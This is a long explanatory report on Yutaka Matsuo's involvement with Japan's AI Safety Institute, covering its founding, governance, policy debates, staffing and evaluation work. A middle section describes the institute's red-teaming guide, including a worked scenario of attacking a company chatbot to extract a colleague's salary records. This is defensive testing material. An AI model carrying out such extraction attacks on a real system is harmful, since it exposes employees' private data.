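# Yutaka Matsuo's position on Japan's AI Safety Institute

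## What is the AI Safety Institute, and what part did Matsuo's council play in creating it?

The AI Safety Institute (AISI or J-AISI) is the Japanese government's body for studying how to evaluate the safety of artificial intelligence. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside a public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, had announced it eight weeks earlier at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council, an expert panel on AI policy. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the panel. There is little evidence in the public record that the institute was his idea or the council's.

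### Matsuo and the AI Strategy Council

Matsuo researches deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. His May 2024 slides, *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* ("Trends in Generative AI and Japan's Prospects"), date his Tokyo doctorate to 2002 and his full professorship to 2019. By May 2024 he was close to the companies that build and sell AI as well as to the people who research it. He had headed the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017 and had been an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investor, since 2019. His laboratory taught more than 12,000 students in the 2023 fiscal year, and 23 startups had grown out of it.

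The AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May 2023. Its first minutes (2023) list eight members: Matsuo, three other academics, a lawyer, and executives from Sony's research arm, the hosting company Sakura Internet and the creative agency Cork. On 26 May the council issued *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), its provisional list of issues. According to Matsuo's later summary, the members wanted developers, providers and users of AI to assess their own risks, with the government joining a wider framework where necessary.

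The council's minutes don't show which opinions were Matsuo's, and they leave out some of the work on that text. At the second meeting (2023), the members spent an hour with ministers, and the minutes list their views as bullet points without names. The members then stayed for two more hours by themselves to settle the wording, which the minutes cover in one sentence.

### What the institute is for and who runs it

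In its June 2024 slides, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, the Japan AI Safety Institute describes its role as supporting the government by surveying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and creating standards. The surveys also cover tools for checking AI systems, technology against disinformation, and the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. The institute also works out how evaluations should run in practice and deals with its counterparts abroad. It is meant to be a hub where companies, universities and ministries share what they know. The slides state that "AISI is not an R&D organization," and none of the tasks they list gives it power to license a model or fine a company.

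The institute is not a separate legal entity. Its secretariat consists of five teams in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency oversee IPA. A liaison committee of ministries, run by the Cabinet Office, sets government policy for the institute. The institute's director chairs a steering committee that reports to the liaison committee. In June 2024, ten ministries and agencies took part, including the police, the foreign ministry and the defence ministry, along with IPA and four public research organisations. By early 2026 the number of ministries and agencies had risen to thirteen, with health, agriculture and transport added, according to the Cabinet Office's slides on its response to ruling-party proposals about the institute (*自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*).

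Although many ministries were involved, the institute's staff was small. The Cabinet Office counted 31 people, including some who also held posts at IPA or at the research institute RIKEN. In December 2025 Sanae Takaichi, by then prime minister, told her ministers to aim for a staff of 200, following Britain's example.

The first director, Akiko Murakami, came from industry. She began as a natural language processing researcher at IBM Japan and later moved into software development. She was chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan when she became director, and she kept that job. At the first meeting of the ministries' liaison committee (2024), she told officials that she had worked with AI as a researcher, developer and user, and that safety had mattered to her in each role.

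### The November meeting

In the autumn of 2023 the council worked mainly on voluntary rules. Japan held the G7 presidency that year, and Kishida had started the Hiroshima AI Process at the Hiroshima summit in May to agree on common rules for generative AI. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed its guiding principles and code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In Japan, two ministries were drafting the AI Guidelines for Business for every company that develops, provides or uses AI. None of these documents would be binding, so the government had to work out how to get companies to follow them.

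The council discussed that question in a forty-minute meeting on 7 November 2023, five days after the UK's AI Safety Summit ended. Officials had suggested outside audits and third-party certification as possible ways to secure compliance. One member supported making companies' governance visible but doubted how much an audit could establish. Another thought that transparency might eventually require legislation. The next morning, Jiji Press reported that the government would consider a third-party certification scheme, in an article mostly about government data for training AI, *生成AI学習、国のデータ提供 来春にも開発企業へ* (2023).

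According to the minutes, no one proposed a safety institute. One member came closest, saying that other countries were moving fast and citing the UK summit and the US president's executive order on AI. This member said Japan had its provisional list of issues but now needed to put out something that went a step further. Matsuo was one of the seven members present, and the minutes don't show which of them made these remarks.

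Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary who led the government's AI team, took up the point in his closing comments. He said he wanted to go a step further and hoped to hold another session before the end of the year where members could suggest new issues. It is unclear whether a separate session took place. Matsuo counted seven council meetings in 2023. The November meeting was the sixth and the December meeting the seventh, so no numbered meeting fell between them. Murai may have been thinking of the December meeting, which took up new tasks. The members may instead have met informally, given what they had done in May, but no public record of such a meeting has surfaced.

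### The plan appears before the council meets

The clearest public proposal for an institute came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. On 14 December, its digital policy headquarters called on the government to create an AI safety institute without delay, in *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023) ("Urgent Proposal on Ensuring AI Safety and Promoting Its Use"). The party wanted the institute to work across ministries and draw on experts in national security and cybersecurity as well as AI. The institute would work with its new British and American counterparts, set standards, carry out research and train people in AI governance. The party argued that the world had already moved on from rule-making to practical work on safety.

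A day later Nikkei Asia, in *ChatGPT, other AI to be studied for military risk by new Japan body* (2023), reported that the government was planning such an organisation and expected to announce it at the AI Strategy Council later that month. By 16 December the Yomiuri Shimbun had also run a story. Its headline, which the blogger tt-ai recorded in *AI Safety Institute*, described a new AI safety organisation that would link up with similar ones in the US and Britain.

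Officials had a plan, and had chosen the council as the place to announce it, at least six days before the council met on 21 December. That matters more than anything the council's members said at the meeting. It is also hard to credit the party with the plan, because the plan reached the press only one day after the party's proposal and was probably under way before the proposal came out. The party and the ministries may well have been working on it together.

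### Kishida's announcement

The council met for twenty-five minutes at the prime minister's office on 21 December 2023. One of the two agenda items was a report on the Hiroshima AI Process and the draft AI Guidelines for Business, and the other was the council's tasks for the coming year. The institute was not on the agenda, was not the subject of any meeting paper, and did not come up in the ministers' opening statements.

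Matsuo presented the tasks for 2024 himself. His paper, the AI Strategy Council's *AI 戦略会議の今後の課題（案）* ("Future Tasks of the AI Strategy Council (Draft)"), gives his title as chair but not his name, and most of its points are suggestions or questions. He suggested that the council examine concrete ways to secure compliance with the guidelines, including new legal or institutional arrangements. He asked whether advanced AI, such as the most capable foundation models, called for an international framework for governance and for sharing safety information. He also raised the disclosure of safety information. Much of the rest of the paper is about disinformation, the competitiveness of Japanese models, and how to get more companies to use AI.

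Matsuo came closest to the institute that day with his question about international exchange. A country that wants to exchange information about the safety of advanced models needs somebody to do it, and dealing with foreign counterparts did become one of the institute's tasks. But he didn't name an organisation or ask for one. The paper also doesn't mention methods for evaluating AI, which Kishida gave as the institute's purpose a few minutes later. Matsuo may have known what was coming and left the news to the prime minister, as a chair in his position normally would, but that would not make him the source of the idea.

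The other members' comments add little. Several praised the speed of the work on the guidelines. One said that the work of a planned Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, and of "various new research institutions" would be important for cooperation abroad. This member may have had the institute in mind, perhaps from newspaper reports, but the phrase is too vague to be sure. Either way, the member was referring to institutions already on their way, not proposing one.

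Speaking last, Kishida said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it. He said Japan needed its own body to work with them, study methods for evaluating safety and draw up standards, so the government would set up an AI Safety Institute, with January as the target. *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, published by Digital Watch, listed other functions the government had in mind, including the accreditation of AI companies. By June 2024, however, the Japan AI Safety Institute described its work in this area only as helping to consider what certification and accreditation should look like.

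Even Kishida's own staff seem to have treated the announcement as a small part of the morning. The English note on the meeting from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Strategy Council* (2023), mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, the guidelines and "other matters", but not the institute.

### How much credit the council can claim

The council arguably played some part in the decision. At its November meeting, a member asked for a further step, the government's AI chief repeated the phrase, and six weeks later the government took one. The council also spent that meeting discussing certification and audits, neither of which is much use until somebody knows how to evaluate an AI system. Matsuo's May 2024 slides list the planned institute among the topics the council discussed in 2023. Another slide includes the institute in a year's worth of Japanese AI measures and says at the end that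 the council discusses them as a whole.

This is weak evidence, though, because "a step further" could have meant almost anything, from a longer list of issues to a law. In a timeline of Japanese policy in his slides, Matsuo wrote only that the establishment of the institute was announced at the council on 21 December, not that the council had recommended it. The Cabinet Office later described the institute as the result of an instruction Kishida gave at the seventh council meeting, which attributes the decision to the prime minister rather than the council.

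The minutes don't rule out a larger role, because they contain only the main opinions, and Matsuo could have advised Murai or Kishida in private at any point that autumn. But nobody has published evidence that he did. Based on the public record, the council helped create the demand for more action on AI safety and then hosted the announcement, while the proposal for an institute became public through the ruling party and the press.

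### The launch, and Matsuo's place outside the institute

The institute launched on 14 February, two weeks after the January target. The ministries' liaison committee first met on 29 February, for thirty-five minutes. Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, asked the ministries to lend the institute people as well as knowledge. A Cabinet Office paper for the meeting included a first timetable: a Japanese translation of the US government's framework for managing AI risk by the end of March, a comparison of that framework with Japan's own guidelines by the end of May, and a draft procedure for red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, in August. The Japanese guidelines came out on 19 April.

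Matsuo is not on the attendance list for 29 February. The 22 attendees were Takaichi, ministry officials, leaders of the public research organisations, and Murakami with her secretary general, Kenji Hiramoto. Matsuo is also not in the executive team that the Japan AI Safety Institute presented that June, and the institute reports to the ministries' committee, not to the AI Strategy Council. The institute can appoint advisers when it needs them, so he could conceivably have an informal role, but he is not listed in a post in any document.

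Matsuo worked with the institute's leadership through other bodies. In August 2024 the AI Strategy Council (2024) met jointly with the new AI Institutional Study Group, which was to examine whether Japan needed an AI law. Matsuo chaired the group and Murakami was his deputy. In December 2025 he chaired the government's expert panel on AI strategy (人工知能戦略専門調査会, 2025), and she attended as a member.

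## What has Matsuo said the institute should do?

Matsuo has said very little about the institute's work. His clearest statement is half a sentence from 26 December 2024, when he was summarising a group's draft report and called the institute's study of methods for making AI safer important. He has said more about AI safety and regulation in general. Those remarks suggest where he might want the institute to fit, but most of them don't depend on its existence.

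### The roundtable with Murakami

On 4 April 2024, seven weeks after the institute's launch, Matsuo joined an online discussion with Murakami and Chizuru Suga, who ran the digital economy division at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Masakazu Toyoda, chairman of the Japan Economic Foundation (JEF), moderated. The foundation's magazine published the conversation as *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* (2024).

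When Toyoda asked about the risks to jobs, social stability and national security, Matsuo answered by describing technical problems. He said it had to be clearer what data AI models learn from. Developers also had to work out how to stop models from producing output that could lead to danger or discrimination, and how to build in guardrails, meaning systems that block such output. He said these problems called for research and development.

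Matsuo didn't say who should do the research, and he never mentioned the institute, even though its director was taking part in the conversation. He may have been thinking of universities and companies, since the institute doesn't consider itself an R&D organisation.

His most detailed complaint that day was about legal uncertainty. He said that staff at Japanese companies avoid taking responsibility and that lawyers' caution makes this worse. If a company trains a model on cloud servers in Singapore, for example, a lawyer will say that Singapore's copyright law might apply. Matsuo thought the real risk was close to zero, but the employee in charge still finds it hard to go ahead. Similarly, if the training data may contain some personal information, lawyers can only say that the whole model might count as personal information, and then nobody can do anything. He wanted the government to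 set precedents, for instance through its own projects, so that individual employees wouldn't have to carry the responsibility. He was asking for official guidance that would make AI easier to build rather than for tighter control.

In her closing remarks in the Japanese text of the roundtable, Suga said the institute could become a very important and interesting part of Japan's AI policy, and that Matsuo would be supporting it too. The conversation ended there, and Matsuo neither confirmed nor qualified this. Suga presumably had some assurance from him, but she didn't say what kind of support she meant. In his own closing comment, shortly before hers, Matsuo said AI policy was in very good shape and should continue as it was.

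### The press briefing in May 2024

Matsuo's paper for the AI Strategy Council's May 2024 meeting was about what generative AI could do for industry. The members heard about the institute from Takaichi, the minister.

*Generative AI and Japanese Initiatives* (Foreign Press Center Japan, 2024) describes an hour-long talk he gave on 31 May to journalists from eight countries. In his slides, he listed the founding of the institute under "response to risk", next to the AI Guidelines for Business. He presented both as examples of Japan playing the best available move, a board-game comparison he had also used at the roundtable. On another slide, he compared Japan's policies with Singapore's national AI strategy and said the new institute would work on one of Singapore's goals, apparently making AI more secure.

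By then, Matsuo was presenting the institute as part of Japan's response to risk, and probably as the place for work on AI security. But he was explaining government policy to the foreign press, and a few words on a slide don't show everything he told them.

### Technology and rules

When the AI Institutional Study Group first met with the council, on 2 August 2024, Matsuo said that Japan had to keep strengthening its use and development of AI, so it was important to make AI safer through both technology and rules. He treated safety as something that growth depends on, and Kishida made the same argument a few minutes later.

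Matsuo's wording may have come from the officials who prepared the joint meeting. According to the minutes, Takaichi had opened the meeting by saying that Japan needed to respond to risk through both technology and rules.

Matsuo also passed on comments from council members who wanted rules that would work in an emergency, even if Japan started small. Speaking for himself, he said that AI was advancing so quickly that Japan had to balance its response to risk with support for innovation. He thought good rules could improve both society and Japan's ability to compete.

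Matsuo didn't mention the institute, though Kishida listed it among his government's achievements and the economy minister promised to help it develop evaluation methods compatible with those of other countries.

### Five measures against risk

The study group met six times and heard from about 15 experts and organisations. On 26 December 2024 it met the council again, this time in front of Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the members accepted a draft interim report without objection, and Matsuo then summarised it.

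He said that Japan should make use of existing laws and guidelines and avoid excessive regulation that would hold back innovation, but still take the measures it couldn't do without. He listed five:

1. The government should buy and use AI responsibly, because its example influences everyone else.
2. Existing laws on particular industries and on product safety should continue to cover AI in medical devices, self-driving vehicles and important infrastructure. The government should revise them as necessary once it sees how people are using AI there.
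3. The state should write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process and encourage companies to follow them. It should also investigate malicious cases and keep track of what the main AI companies are doing. These steps would deal with many kinds of risk, including those from large general-purpose models.
4. Japan should develop and adopt technology that reduces risk, such as tools for tracing where a piece of content came from. The institute's study of methods for improving AI safety is also important.
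5. The government should coordinate AI policy more strongly from the centre, because the policy covers so many fields and involves so many organisations.

The institute has only one task in this list, and it is technical. The state is responsible for writing guidelines, investigating malicious cases and gathering information from major developers. Matsuo didn't explain the division. One plausible reason is that the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and a company may share less about a model's weaknesses with a body that could later investigate it.

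Matsuo described the institute's task a little more broadly than the government usually did. Kishida had spoken of evaluating safety, and Ishiba, replying to Matsuo, promised to support safety standards and evaluation methods. Matsuo spoke of methods for improving safety. The difference could matter because a test can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but preventing them takes other techniques. If he chose the word deliberately, he was bringing the institute's task closer to the research he had called for in April. More likely it was shorthand, since he was summarizing a whole report in a few minutes.

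It is also unclear how much of the sentence about the institute was Matsuo's. He clearly endorsed the text, since he chaired the group, recommended its conclusions to the prime minister and took charge of any final minor corrections to the draft. But Murakami, the deputy chair, may have shaped the sentence as much as he did.

### Soft law and hard law

At the end of the December meeting, Matsuo said he had been very impressed by a point from the study group's session earlier that day. The point was that the scheme was more than a simple choice between soft law (guidance that nobody is forced to follow) and hard law (binding legislation), and might be the most advanced in the world. It used soft law where that was needed, and the government would also be able to react quickly because it would have stronger central coordination, some power to investigate, and a way of asking companies for information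 about their transparency and conduct. The idea seems to have come from the members, but Matsuo adopted it.

The group had heard good arguments for both kinds of law. After the August meeting, one member described explaining the AI Guidelines for Business to foreign companies, who moved on to another subject when they heard there was no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. The member wanted binding rules kept to a minimum, but thought the state might need the power to make companies hand over information. Another member warned that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, developers would have no reason to work in Japan. Neither member is named in the minutes. A law that lets the state ask questions but leaves most conduct to guidelines is a reasonable compromise between the two positions.

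### How the AI Act divided the work

The group finished its interim report in February 2025, after a month of public comment, and the government based its bill on the report. In the bill's official outline, the government gave two reasons for a new law. One was that Japan had fallen behind. Its private investment in AI was about $700 million in 2023, the twelfth highest in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. The other was public anxiety. In a KPMG survey, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

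Parliament passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act closely follows the division of work in Matsuo's summary. According to the Cabinet Office's outline, the state writes guidelines that match international norms, gathers information, and analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests. It can also guide and advise companies, which must cooperate with its measures. An AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, provides the central coordination.

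The outline doesn't mention the institute, whose work continued under the government's strategy. In July 2025, FPCJ (2025) published slides by Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for AI policy, summarising that year's strategy. The slides list studying AI security and developing tools for it as the institute's job. Gathering information about large technology companies' safety measures appears separately, under another heading. The government separated technical work from oversight, as Matsuo's summary did.

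The Act has no penalties and is closer to soft law than Matsuo's remarks suggested. In the expert panel's April 2026 discussion, the law professor Naoto Ikegai said that the Act's system for gathering information was voluntary, and that the difficulty now was to make the state's guidance more effective. A member of the AI Strategy Council had defended the lack of penalties in June 2025, arguing that officials are often reluctant to use a law with penalties when a case is unclear, while under a law without them both officials and companies can raise problems early. Matsuo repeated the point when he summed up the discussion, but he didn't say whether he agreed. The argument makes sense for companies that want to cooperate, but the "power to investigate" that Matsuo described is fairly weak for those that don't.

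Matsuo also testified about the bill before the House of Representatives. He later recalled arguing there that Japan has a lot of room to grow because it has been slow to digitise and adopt AI. On 24 April 2025 the House's Cabinet Committee attached a resolution to the bill asking the government to promote research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and aims. The request was the committee's, but Matsuo had called for similar research at the roundtable.

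### Silence since the Act

The council met on 2 June 2025, five days after the Act passed. Matsuo said nothing about the institute in his closing remarks, which the minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), report at some length. He summed up the members' comments, then spoke about AI in medicine, public administration and robotics, and about training people and creating startups. He also wanted Japan to reduce its trade deficit in digital services and to help Asian and developing countries build AI.

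That September, the members of the expert panel that was to advise on the government's basic plan for AI elected him chair. In the minutes of the panel's first four meetings, which name the speakers, other members and ministers repeatedly call for a stronger institute, but he never mentions it.

At the September meeting, Murakami wanted the institute to be the command centre of Japan's AI safety strategy. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, wanted it to have more staff and money, and asked for a discussion of third-party certification. Matsuo said Japan could compete with the rest of the world with the right strategy. In November the new AI minister, Kimi Onoda, said she wanted to speed up plans to strengthen the institute. Matsuo called AI a central pillar of economic growth that also needed very careful and responsible handling. That is his strongest expression of caution on the panel, but he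 didn't connect it to any organisation.

In December the members argued about what the institute should do. Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, hoped it would expand but also wanted a specialist organisation within the government to monitor AI more widely and act as a think tank. Murakami opposed creating new bodies when experts were so scarce, and asked the government to define the institute's role instead. Ren Ito, a co-founder of the AI company Sakana AI, was happy for the institute to go beyond safety but warned against making it responsible for everything. Matsuo said the country's AI strategy should make clear, among other things, how central coordination should work. This was relevant to the disagreement between Kawahara and Murakami, but he didn't take a side.

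His remarks in April 2026 were about strategy as a whole. He wanted Japan to decide how to deal with the United States, middle powers and developing countries, and what to expect of groups at home, from students to banks. He also wanted it to organise its policy tools, including laws, guidelines and certification, into a system. He didn't suggest that the institute assess AI systems for certification, though it would be an obvious candidate. At the same meeting, Murakami said the institute should help Japan develop its own ways of measuring AI in each field and bring companies together with the ministries that supervise them.

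Matsuo's silence is not evidence of opposition. The minutes record only each speaker's main points, and he usually spoke near the end, when his job was to sum up the discussion. Murakami was also on the panel and could speak for the institute. The detailed work took place elsewhere. A Cabinet Office paper from April 2026 shows that a working group had discussed strengthening the institute three times in February and March. Matsuo had proposed the panel's working groups and was still chairing the panel in June 2026, so he had many chances to influence the institute's future outside the main meetings.

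## How does the institute evaluate AI, and does its work meet the needs Matsuo named?

The institute mainly helps companies test their own AI systems. It has written guides, released a free testing tool and worked on technical standards. By July 2026 it had reported no tests of leading AI models, apart from its part in joint exercises with other countries. Its work meets some of the needs Matsuo named at the April 2024 roundtable. Companies now have a better way to look for the problems he raised, but the institute leaves most of the work of fixing them to developers and other research bodies.

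### What companies should test

The institute's basic document, the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), updates a guide from September 2024 and covers systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The institute took six broad aims from the AI Guidelines for Business (respect for people, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency) and derived ten properties that a company can check. In July 2026 it added two more for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence. To identify the risks of agents, its staff collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 publications.

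| Property | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | Does the system refuse to help with cyberattacks, terrorism or other crimes? |
| False information and manipulation | Do its answers agree with the documents it found? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Does an answer stay the same when only a person's race, gender or age changes? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Does it avoid harmful answers when people use it for something its makers didn't plan? |
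| Privacy | Can anyone recover personal information from its training data? |
| Security | Can a user get past its defences and operate the systems behind it? |
| Explainability | Can it show the sources of an answer? |
| Robustness | Does it answer consistently when someone rewords a question? |
| Data quality | Do its developers keep track of where their data came from? |
| Verifiability | Do logs and technical documents allow somebody to check how it works? |
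| Independent behaviour (agents) | Can people observe and control risky actions, such as deleting files? |
| Contact with outside systems (agents) | Does it avoid leaking information or sending harmful requests? |

Many of these checks have no pass mark. A company can measure how offensive its chatbot's answers are, for example, but it has to decide what score is acceptable. This is reasonable for a guide that covers everything from shopping assistants to medical software. It also means two companies can follow the guide and end up with very different standards.

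The guide mostly covers harm to the people who use a system and, since July, to the networks and databases that the system reaches. It largely excludes harm to the rest of society. In the 2025 version, the institute explained that experts in Japan and abroad were still discussing how to evaluate such harm.

### Who does the testing

The main testers are the managers who develop or supply the system. They should check the data before training, then the model, and then the whole system, including any databases and outside services connected to it. Different managers may run these checks, since one company often builds a model and another puts it into a product. The institute wants them to repeat the tests while the system is in use. It sees outside evaluators as a useful addition, but doesn't require them.

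Software can do some of the testing, for instance by searching answers for forbidden text or having another language model grade them. The institute doesn't think software can cover everything, so it also recommends red teaming. Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes fifteen steps, beginning with a proposal to management and ending with a check that repairs have worked. The person who plans the attacks must be independent of the system's managers. Experts in the field, such as doctors and medical lawyers for a health service, should help. The first exercise should normally take place before release and be repeated afterwards, especially when the system changes.

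The attack planner reports what the team tried, what succeeded and what might fix the weaknesses. The system's manager then writes the final report, including the consequences for the business, and draws up an improvement plan for senior management to approve. So an independent tester finds the weaknesses, but the people responsible for the product largely decide how serious they are. A manager with a release date to meet may be tempted to play them down. The company's risk department is also supposed to be involved, which helps, but it works for the same company.

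### An example: a chatbot for company documents

The institute tried red teaming on a system that searches a set of documents and has a language model write answers based on what it finds. It used the results to expand its guide in the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025). The accompanying sample reports are about a chatbot for a company's internal business data.

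Suppose a company wants a chatbot of this kind to answer its employees' questions about pay and holidays. The files it searches contain the company's rules, but somebody has also left salary records among them. Under the two guides, the work might go like this:

1. **Data.** The company checks that the files are accurate, that it knows where they came from, and that they don't contain personal information that they shouldn't. It ought to find the salary records at this point, but suppose it misses them.
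2. **Model.** The company, or the developer that supplies the model, checks that the model gives consistent answers and refuses to produce abuse.
3. **Whole system.** Testers compare the chatbot's answers with the rules it found and check that it shows its sources. They also check whether it can open files that the employee asking the question has no right to read.
4. **Red teaming.** The attack planner maps how information moves through the system and lists the information that needs protection. With the personnel department, the planner writes a scenario in which an ordinary employee obtains a colleague's salary. The team tries individual questions first and then attacks the whole system.
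5. **Repair.** If the team gets hold of a salary record, it warns the managers immediately, without waiting for the report. The company might remove the records that day and correct the access rights later. Testers then use their notes to repeat the attack.

The language model in this example might work perfectly. The fault is in the access rights, and testing the model alone would not reveal it. This is the best argument for the institute's attention to whole systems, because most Japanese companies are more likely to build a chatbot like this than to train a large model.

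If the repeated attack fails, the company still can't be sure that the chatbot is safe, because language models don't always respond to the same question in the same way. The institute also warns that no defence is guaranteed to work, so it recommends using several at once and continuing to adjust them.

### What the institute has produced

The institute's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), describes its more recent work. The institute's most practical product is probably an open-source testing tool, released in September 2025 with test data based on the two guides. Companies can use it for free or adapt it. In October the institute formed a task force of about ten companies to suggest improvements, and about 100 people came to an open meeting in February 2026. That shows some interest in the tool, but not how many companies use it to test their systems.

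It also started a project to build Japanese safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and rules for scoring the answers. Satoshi Sekine, who works on language models at the National Institute of Informatics, is also a deputy director of the AI Safety Institute. In *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト* (2025), he argued that developers can't impose a definition of safety because users ultimately decide, but that developers still need specific tests based on general guidelines. The draft had eight broad categories and twelve narrower ones. By May 2026 the project was called JAI-Trust, according to Akiko Murakami's *AISIの活動紹介* (2026).

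Other guides cover data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations have joined a working group that tries out evaluation in areas such as robotics and healthcare. The institute's staff also help Japan take part in developing ISO/IEC 42007, an international standard for assessing whether AI systems meet set requirements.

There is much less to report on the institute's evaluation of leading models. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The main points listed by the Cabinet Office include sharing evaluation practices, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing where AI is heading, but not access to models before release. In its annual report, the institute says it will start building its own capacity to evaluate AI and hopes to use it later to study how people might misuse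 the most advanced models.

Japan AISI's July 2026 overview, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)*, shows an evaluation and research team but no results from tests of leading models. The need for such tests has grown. In June 2026, the government drafted a revision of its AI Basic Plan six months after adopting it, partly because models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had increased the risk of cyberattacks. The draft calls for more cooperation with AI developers and foreign agencies, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

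### Staff and budget

The institute still had only about 30 staff in March 2026. By its own count, its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office each had about 60, and the British institute about 200. A Cabinet Office comparison lists 380 million yen for the Japanese institute, from the supplementary budget for the 2024 fiscal year, and an initial budget of £100 million, or about 20 billion yen, for the British one. These figures aren't directly comparable, and the Japanese institute may have had other money, but differences in accounting are unlikely to explain all of a more than fiftyfold gap.

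Takaichi's target of 200 staff is well above what the government formally adopted that month. The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved on 23 December 2025, calls for roughly doubling the staff immediately, to about 60. Three months later, the number of staff had hardly changed.

The institute says recruiting is hard because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what it can offer them. It also has to work with many organisations whose rules for handling information differ, which slows it down. A larger budget would help with equipment and contracts but wouldn't by itself change the pay rules.

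### How this compares with what Matsuo wanted

The institute has made some progress on Matsuo's first concern, knowing what data AI models are trained on. In its guides, it tells developers to record where their data came from and check it for bias, personal information and dangerous content. But many Japanese companies use models built by someone else, and they may not be able to find out what those models were trained on. The institute can recommend but not require that developers disclose this, and the AI Act has no penalties for refusing. The guides also don't answer Matsuo's legal question of whether some personal information in the training data affects the status of the whole model.

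The institute's work fits Matsuo's concerns best on dangerous and discriminatory output. The evaluation guide covers both, and the benchmark project should give developers more consistent ways to measure them, but measuring such output doesn't prevent it. The red-teaming guide describes guardrails in the form of filters that check questions and answers, as well as changes to the model itself, but companies still have to choose, build and maintain them.

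Other organisations, including some of the institute's partners, are doing the research that Matsuo called for. Sekine described safety training for a Japanese model with 172 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The researchers trained it on examples of careful answers and on 68,000 artificial safety examples. According to Sekine, the result was far safer and more useful than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was almost three years old by then, which makes it a weak comparison, but this is the kind of work Matsuo had in mind. The National Institute of Informatics, where Sekine works, has a partnership agreement with the institute, so the results can be used in the benchmarks. This division of labour seems sensible for an institute with 30 people, as long as somebody pays for the research.

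### The limits of audits and certificates

According to the council's minutes, the unnamed member who questioned audits at the November 2023 meeting argued that an audit can cover only part of a system, may not be able to deal with unfairness and bias, and can go out of date if the AI continues to learn.

The institute has a good answer to the last point, which is to test again after release and whenever the system changes. Its answer on bias is weaker. A company can check whether a chatbot treats men and women differently, but some bias is unavoidable, and the institute leaves the company to judge whether the remaining bias is acceptable. More testing won't settle that, because people disagree about what is fair.

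The same member worried that an AI certificate could look like approval of a model for every purpose. Some companies that held the PrivacyMark, a Japanese certificate for handling personal information, had recently had incidents. The member also warned that strict checklists could add paperwork without making anything safer. Another member pointed out that people may trust a service because it comes from an approved company, and then combine it with other services in a way that causes problems.

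Testing whole systems addresses much of this second concern, and the July 2026 additions on agents and outside systems address more of it. The concern about misleading certificates is unresolved. The institute is working with certification bodies and standards experts to study how certification should work, but one of its stated aims is to find a winning approach for Japan. A certificate that helps Japanese companies sell AI abroad would be valuable, but those companies would also have a reason to make it sound as broad as possible. The simplest safeguard would be to print on each certificate which version of the system the testers examined, for what use and when.

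### The shortage of government experts

The Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) records a different problem, raised by an unnamed council member in May 2024. The member argued that as AI policy became more specific, the government would need more expertise of its own to avoid regulatory capture, in which officials serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. The member wanted the government to consider how to bring more specialists into public bodies, including the institute.

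In January 2026 the economy ministry admitted that the institute's small staff and budget had left it without adequate capacity on safety and security. The ministry responded with a plan for "fundamental strengthening", and the doubling of staff is part of the same effort. Neither directly addresses the risk of capture by industry. The institute depends on companies for advice on its tools, and its director is still an executive at the insurance group Sompo. There is no evidence that these ties have distorted its work, and without them it would know much less about how companies use AI. The risk will be greater if it starts to judge the products of companies that advise it.

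The Cabinet Office describes the institute as a neutral public body that verifies the safety of AI, but for now that is more a goal than a description of its work. To do that job, the institute would need enough specialists of its own to test a company's model and disagree with the company about the results.

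## How does the institute's work abroad fit Matsuo's view of Japan's role?

In April 2024 Matsuo thought Japan's balanced approach to AI policy gave it a chance to be noticed abroad. The institute has since joined nine other bodies in an international network whose members test AI models together, which fits that view fairly well. But Britain and Singapore have led most of the testing, and the institute has done only part of what Matsuo later asked Japan to do for developing countries. He has made no known public remark about the network in English or Japanese.

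### Matsuo's comparison

At the roundtable with Murakami, Toyoda asked Matsuo to compare Japan's position with the European Union's from a developer's point of view. Matsuo answered that the EU had taken a strong regulatory position and the United States was focusing on innovation, while Japan and Britain were balancing the two. He thought this put Japan in a very good position to make its presence felt. In the Japanese text, but not the English version, he added that it was rare for Japan to lead the international debate on a cutting-edge technology, or even to have a visible part in it.

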